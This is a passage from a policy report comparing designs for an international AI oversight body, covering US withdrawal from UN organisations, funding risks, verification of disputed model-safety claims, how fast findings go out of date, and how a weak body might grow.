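On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity. The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect two weeks later, a year after he announced it. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

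The damage depended on what each organisation had relied on the United States for. The WHO had relied on it for money and, expecting to lose its largest donor, cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and prepared to shed nearly a quarter of its staff. The IPCC is much cheaper to run because its authors are volunteers, but it had lost American help before the order. In 2025 NASA cancelled the contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions, and American officials missed a planning meeting in China.

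American scientists can still write for the IPCC, but their government will have no delegation at the sessions where other governments approve the summaries line by line. It won't be able to weaken the wording, but it also won't have agreed to it, and the main purpose of line-by-line approval was to secure that agreement.

A government can weaken a panel by leaving the institutions that support it. The UN AI panel could suffer in this way, although the United States is not among its listed donors. UNESCO helped review the candidates and lends the panel staff. The three people who help draft the panel's reports work for the United Nations University, another of the 66 organisations on Trump's list.

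Politicians can also threaten an organisation's funding after an unwelcome finding. After IARC's glyphosate decision, Republican members of the US House of Representatives questioned whether the United States should keep funding the agency. An organisation that depends on one donor has to take such a threat seriously, even if its scientists ignore it.

Tucker and colleagues suggest that governments pay into a common pool, so that no donor funds a particular piece of work. Capping each government's share would also help. If three governments each paid a third of the budget, losing one would mean dismissing staff or immediately finding another donor. If no member could pay more than 10%, a reserve worth a tenth of the annual budget would cover the loss of any one member for a year. That would be a modest sum for an assessment panel, but a verification body would be harder to protect because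 inspectors and laboratories are expensive. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, and the United States is supposed to pay about a quarter of it.

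## What designs are on offer, and how do they compare?

Most proposals for an international body on AI follow one of five designs: an assessment panel, a network of national testing institutes, an agency with its own inspectors, a technical body run jointly by the United States and China, or a process led by scientists outside government. An assessment panel can run on volunteers and a modest budget, while inspectors need salaries, laboratories and a legal right to enter buildings.

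### Panels that summarise research

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in 2023, before the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel existed. Governments would create it, and experts from many countries would write its assessments. It would have no power over companies.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues suggested that a broad UN assessment could run beside a narrower scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. That is roughly what has happened. A government that distrusts the UN can now read the other report instead. But Bommasani points out that parallel work, which usually helps people gather evidence, can get in the way when they are trying to form a common view. If the two reports describe the same risk differently, governments can quote whichever suits them.

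The main objection to a panel is that it has too little research to summarise. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, and that AI has nothing comparable. They suggest that a commission could publish research agendas and hold workshops to attract scientists to neglected questions. This would help with questions that outsiders can study, but not with evidence that companies keep private. Ho and colleagues are unsure about the commission, and think that less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

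### Testing institutes that could stop a model

The existing network of government institutes runs joint tests but cannot require developers to take part. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model to accept audits of the model, its security and its management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

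The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 did not go nearly as far. In the text on Government.nl, they recognise that the network can help make test results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

Halting a project worth billions of dollars would be hard to justify based on today's tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. They cite a reply from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. An inconclusive test would then delay a model instead of letting it through.

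That rule would make developers, rather than the public, bear the consequences of the tests' errors, but it would not make the tests more accurate. Each institute would also still belong to a government, so foreign companies would suspect it of rating their models doubtful more often than domestic ones.

### An agency with inspectors

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with three jobs modelled on the IAEA's: setting safety standards, monitoring whether countries and companies keep to them, and helping spread the benefits of AI. Any country could join. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. This would be a strong incentive for a country that needs to buy chips. It might work less well on China, which already faces American limits on chip sales, unless joining meant relaxing those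 limits.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took up the comparison with the IAEA in September 2026 when he launched the call for control of frontier models, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). His co-sponsor, Finnish president Alexander Stubb, also preferred something like the IAEA within the UN. But he wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the body just for being under the UN, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports.

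The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is cautiously worded. It asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could "enable verification", which might mean sending inspectors or just helping countries check one another. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call does not specify the thresholds that would trigger action or create a compulsory testing regime.

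In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for a body with a narrower job. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters, the body would set standards for containing models that are good at hacking and keep a register of serious security incidents. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

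An agency could also certify countries, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, instead of inspecting companies. Ho and colleagues explain that governments keep flights from uncertified countries out of their airspace, and could refuse AI imports in the same way. The agency would see fewer secrets, but it would have to trust national regulators to be honest about their own companies.

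Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible because AI development may be secret, the technology spreads quickly, and it has a huge number of users. Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but argues that inspectors can monitor its training.

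### A body run by the two main powers

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would put the United States and China in charge, although other countries could join later. They chose this design because they estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more powerful AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The treaty would set strict limits on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for anything between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The researchers estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the legal maximum. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they could make a model more dangerous without any extra computing power.

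Scher and colleagues accept that neither government has the political will for this treaty and that it would require the United States to give up its lead. They offer the treaty as a goal, with a staged plan for reaching it.

However, the two countries could set up the joint body without the ban. They could ask a small joint team to check a much weaker promise, such as that developers had run certain tests before releasing a model. Even that would go well beyond the current dialogue, which Bessent described as a way to guard against risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

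### Researchers who do not wait for governments

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the AI conference, to organise a scientific consensus on AI policy. Researchers would argue about what the evidence means and record where they agree. He distinguishes this from collecting evidence, which he thinks the International AI Safety Report already does well. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and many more could take part online through the system it uses to review papers. The consensus process would have no power over anyone, but it would not need a government's permission.

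Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry pays for much of NeurIPS, supplies many of its attendees, and has a presence in its leadership. He thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. This is not very convincing, because a reviewer who has worked with an author can pass the paper to someone else, whereas a large share of the field has a stake in whether governments restrict frontier models. NeurIPS could at least publish the results separately for people with and without industry ties, so that readers could see whether the two groups disagreed.

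Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani does not expect them to agree on everything, and proposes that they report their disagreements, as the IPCC does. Knowing that researchers are split over a risk would still help a government that had heard only one side.

### Are AI chips like plutonium?

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The case for copying the nuclear system in particular rests on four premises, some of which fit AI much better than others.

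Chips do well as **a scarce input that inspectors can count**. Belfield notes that the sensitive nuclear goods under an international supplier group's export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies. Chips also have serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies at a nuclear power station.

But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard drops about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in six years, less than the price of the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring.

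Plutonium also ends up inside the bomb, so inspectors who account for all of it know that nobody has used it in a weapon. Chips stay in the data centre after training, but the model can be moved elsewhere, so an inspector could find every chip in place and still not know where the model is.

**Facilities that are hard to hide.** Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce. A site that large would be easy to see in satellite images, but the images would not show what the computers were doing. A developer that learned to spread training over many smaller sites would be harder to spot. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could do this, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing needed.

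Belfield counts only five to ten very large companies that can afford to train frontier models, so an agency would have few developers to watch. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, far more people will have the model.

An AI agency would also face a political difficulty that the IAEA has largely avoided, because it would have to inspect the United States and China above all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept some inspections voluntarily.

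**An agreed line between permitted and forbidden.** The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because everyone knows roughly what a nuclear weapon is, but nobody has agreed on which AI models are too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers would review the threshold once a year and others every couple of months.

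Computing power is also only a stand-in for risk. Setting the limit by the risk itself would be better, but there is still no agreed way to model it. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them.

Belfield expects evaluations to settle more of this as evidence accumulates. Evaluations have helped, but the two trials of novices published in 2026 gave very different impressions of the same danger. Inspectors could probably use methods from nuclear inspections to find out who is training large models, but they would need other methods to decide whether a finished model is safe to release.

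### One doubtful claim, five ways to check it

Suppose governments have agreed on a limit to how much an AI model may help a beginner make a virus. An American company says its new model is below the limit, but China does not believe it. The company keeps the model's weights secret.

**The assessment panel.** China could raise the matter the next time the UN panel's co-chairs meet governments. The panel might agree to write a brief. After the Hugging Face attack, that took about two months. The panel would see only what the company had made public, so it could say whether the company had used a suitable test, but could not find out whether the company had hidden a bad result, as China suspects.

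**The testing network.** China was not a founding member of the network and would probably have to ask a member to act for it. The American institute could test the model within weeks if the company cooperated. America's allies might accept the result, but China would have little reason to. A test by Singapore's institute would be more persuasive, but the United States could block it by cutting off foreign users, as it did in June 2026.

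The network would do much better if the roles were reversed and the Chinese model had open weights. The American institute could download the model, run its own tests without asking anyone in China, and give the US government an answer that it trusted.

Under the **agency** design, any member could ask for an inspection, and the agency could also start one. If it followed the timetable for chemical challenge inspections, its inspectors would enter the site less than five days after arriving in the country. They could look for unreported results straight away and run a sealed test soon afterwards. Repeating the eight-week laboratory trial with beginners would take much longer.

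Governments without their own experts would have good reason to accept the agency's answer. China might want to know who the inspectors were. If the agency found against the company, the United States could reject the finding, as Russia did when inspectors blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks.

With a **joint body**, China would have the right to request a test, and its own experts would watch it. This would give China more reason to believe a reassuring result than any other design would. The result could come within weeks if the two sides had already agreed on the test. If they had not, nobody could break a tie, because the body would have only two members. Other countries would have less reason to believe the result.

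Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the joint body would mainly check how much computing power the company had used. That check would give a definite result, but it would not answer China's question, because a fairly small model trained on the right biological data could stay within the limit and still be dangerous.

**The scientists.** Any researcher could raise the question at NeurIPS, but the conference meets once a year and attendees would see only published work, so China could not learn there whether the company had cheated. The conference could be very useful before the dispute began, when American and Chinese scientists could use it to agree on what a fair test looks like. That would be easier while nobody knew whose model would fail.

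The joint body and the agency would both need such a test. Without one, the United States and China could disagree about whether a model had passed, even if both had watched it answer the same questions.

### How quickly does an answer go out of date?

Even a finding that everyone believes may soon be out of date. The UN panel says the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At the four-month rate, it would grow eightfold between yearly reports.

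The gap is actually larger, because authors have to stop collecting evidence before they publish. The evidence in the 2026 International AI Safety Report was about two months old when the report was published. If the next edition takes a year, that evidence will be about 14 months old when it is replaced.

| Source of the finding | Age of the evidence | Growth in task length since then, if it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
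| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly report, just before the next edition | 14 months | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Rapid brief, when it appears | 2 months | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Standing inspection with monthly checks | Up to 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

The table shows why a yearly report is a poor source of reassurance about the newest models, although being able to complete a task eleven times as long does not make a model eleven times as dangerous.

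If a panel reports that no AI model can help a beginner make a virus, a new release could prove it wrong within weeks, whereas a finding that one model can will still be true next year. Panels could therefore put an expiry date on reassuring findings or name the models they apply to.

Rapid briefs would help, despite getting less review. Standing inspection is the only one of the three that could catch a change before a company announced it, but it is also the most expensive and intrusive. However, an agency could count chips every few months and keep its fastest checks for models about to be released, instead of inspecting everything monthly.

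Rules can also go out of date. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow, so even an agency with excellent inspectors could end up enforcing an outdated threshold. Letting technical staff adjust the threshold within agreed limits would help, because governments would not have to renegotiate it each time.

### The designs side by side

No design does well on every criterion. Governments are generally least likely to accept the designs that could give assessors the most information.

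| Design | Credibility | Legitimacy | Access | Speed | Political feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment panel | Medium: respected experts, but they cannot check companies' figures | High for the UN panel, which has members from every region, although the United States opposed their appointment | Low: public information and whatever companies volunteer | Medium: about two months for a brief, a year for a full report | High: two already exist |
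| Network of testing institutes | High among allies, low in China: it makes its own measurements, but the testers work for governments | Medium: only ten founding members, mostly rich countries | Medium: often good, but companies and governments can withdraw it | High: weeks, and sometimes before release | High for joint tests, low for the power to stop a model |
| Agency with inspectors | Medium at first: it could check company records, but tests cannot yet certify safety | High if most countries join and have a say in the rules | High on paper: inspectors could enter, though a state might still refuse | High once it is working, but it could take years to set up | Low: it needs the United States and China to accept inspectors |
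| Joint US–China body | High in both countries, lower elsewhere: each side's experts would see the evidence | Low: two countries would judge for everyone | High: both would have to open up to get the same in return | High if they agree on the tests, otherwise it could stall | Low: they have agreed only to talk and to report incidents |
| Scientists outside government | Medium: great expertise, but strong ties to industry | Medium: open to researchers, with no formal role for governments or the public | Low: published research | Low: one main meeting a year | High: no government has to agree |

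The low feasibility ratings could change. According to VOA, President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But in the same week he said that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Together, these statements seem to leave more room for an arrangement with China than for a UN agency.

### Can a weak body grow into a strong one?

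Belfield thinks it can, and describes five steps. National institutes would first test the leading models, then build up their network. Governments would use AI summits to agree on safety standards, and the network's successor would begin to monitor whether companies followed them. Finally, the successor would try out inspections of data centres.

The first two steps have largely happened. The third has gone badly, since the United States used the 2025 summit to play down safety. But part of the fourth could start now, without a treaty. Belfield's least intrusive form of monitoring is to check whether companies have published what they promised, and someone could also compare a company's security policy with what outside auditors found.

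The IAEA is his main evidence that an international body can start small and grow. Its first rules for inspections, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now has 178 member countries, and its inspections are much more thorough.

That history is less encouraging than it looks, because progress was slower than AI allows at the pace shown in the table above. The IAEA got its broader inspection rules in 1997, 40 years after it was founded, and only after Iraq had embarrassed it. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors for half a century. The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts worked for 18 years before governments wanted their design.

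Governments can move faster when they want to. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an essay in IPS Journal by a former OECD official, gives two examples of bodies that didn't have to grow slowly out of something weaker. Governments set up the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and they created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering.

Both began with a fairly small group of countries that wanted much the same thing. The oil importers who founded the energy agency did not need the oil exporters to agree. A group of American allies could found an AI agency just as quickly, but it would not include China. Ho and colleagues warn that starting with a small group, though it makes decisions easier, may make it harder to bring in other countries later. The Financial Action Task Force is a partial exception. Many countries outside it follow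 its standards because they see a benefit in doing so.

Planning for growth can also provoke resistance, as the American vote against the UN panel's members suggests. Founders could reduce the fear of later powers by requiring in the mandate that the countries affected by any new power consent to it. This would slow the body down, but a reluctant government could join without committing to inspections.

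Of the existing bodies, the testing network seems the most likely to develop into a stronger one. It has laboratories, full-time staff and experience of running the same test in several countries, whereas the UN panel would have to become a different kind of organisation before it could inspect anything. The United States and China could start separately by comparing their scores on an open-weight model, as the network did when it began. Neither would have to reveal a secret, and they would find out whether their testers can agree before anything important depends on it.
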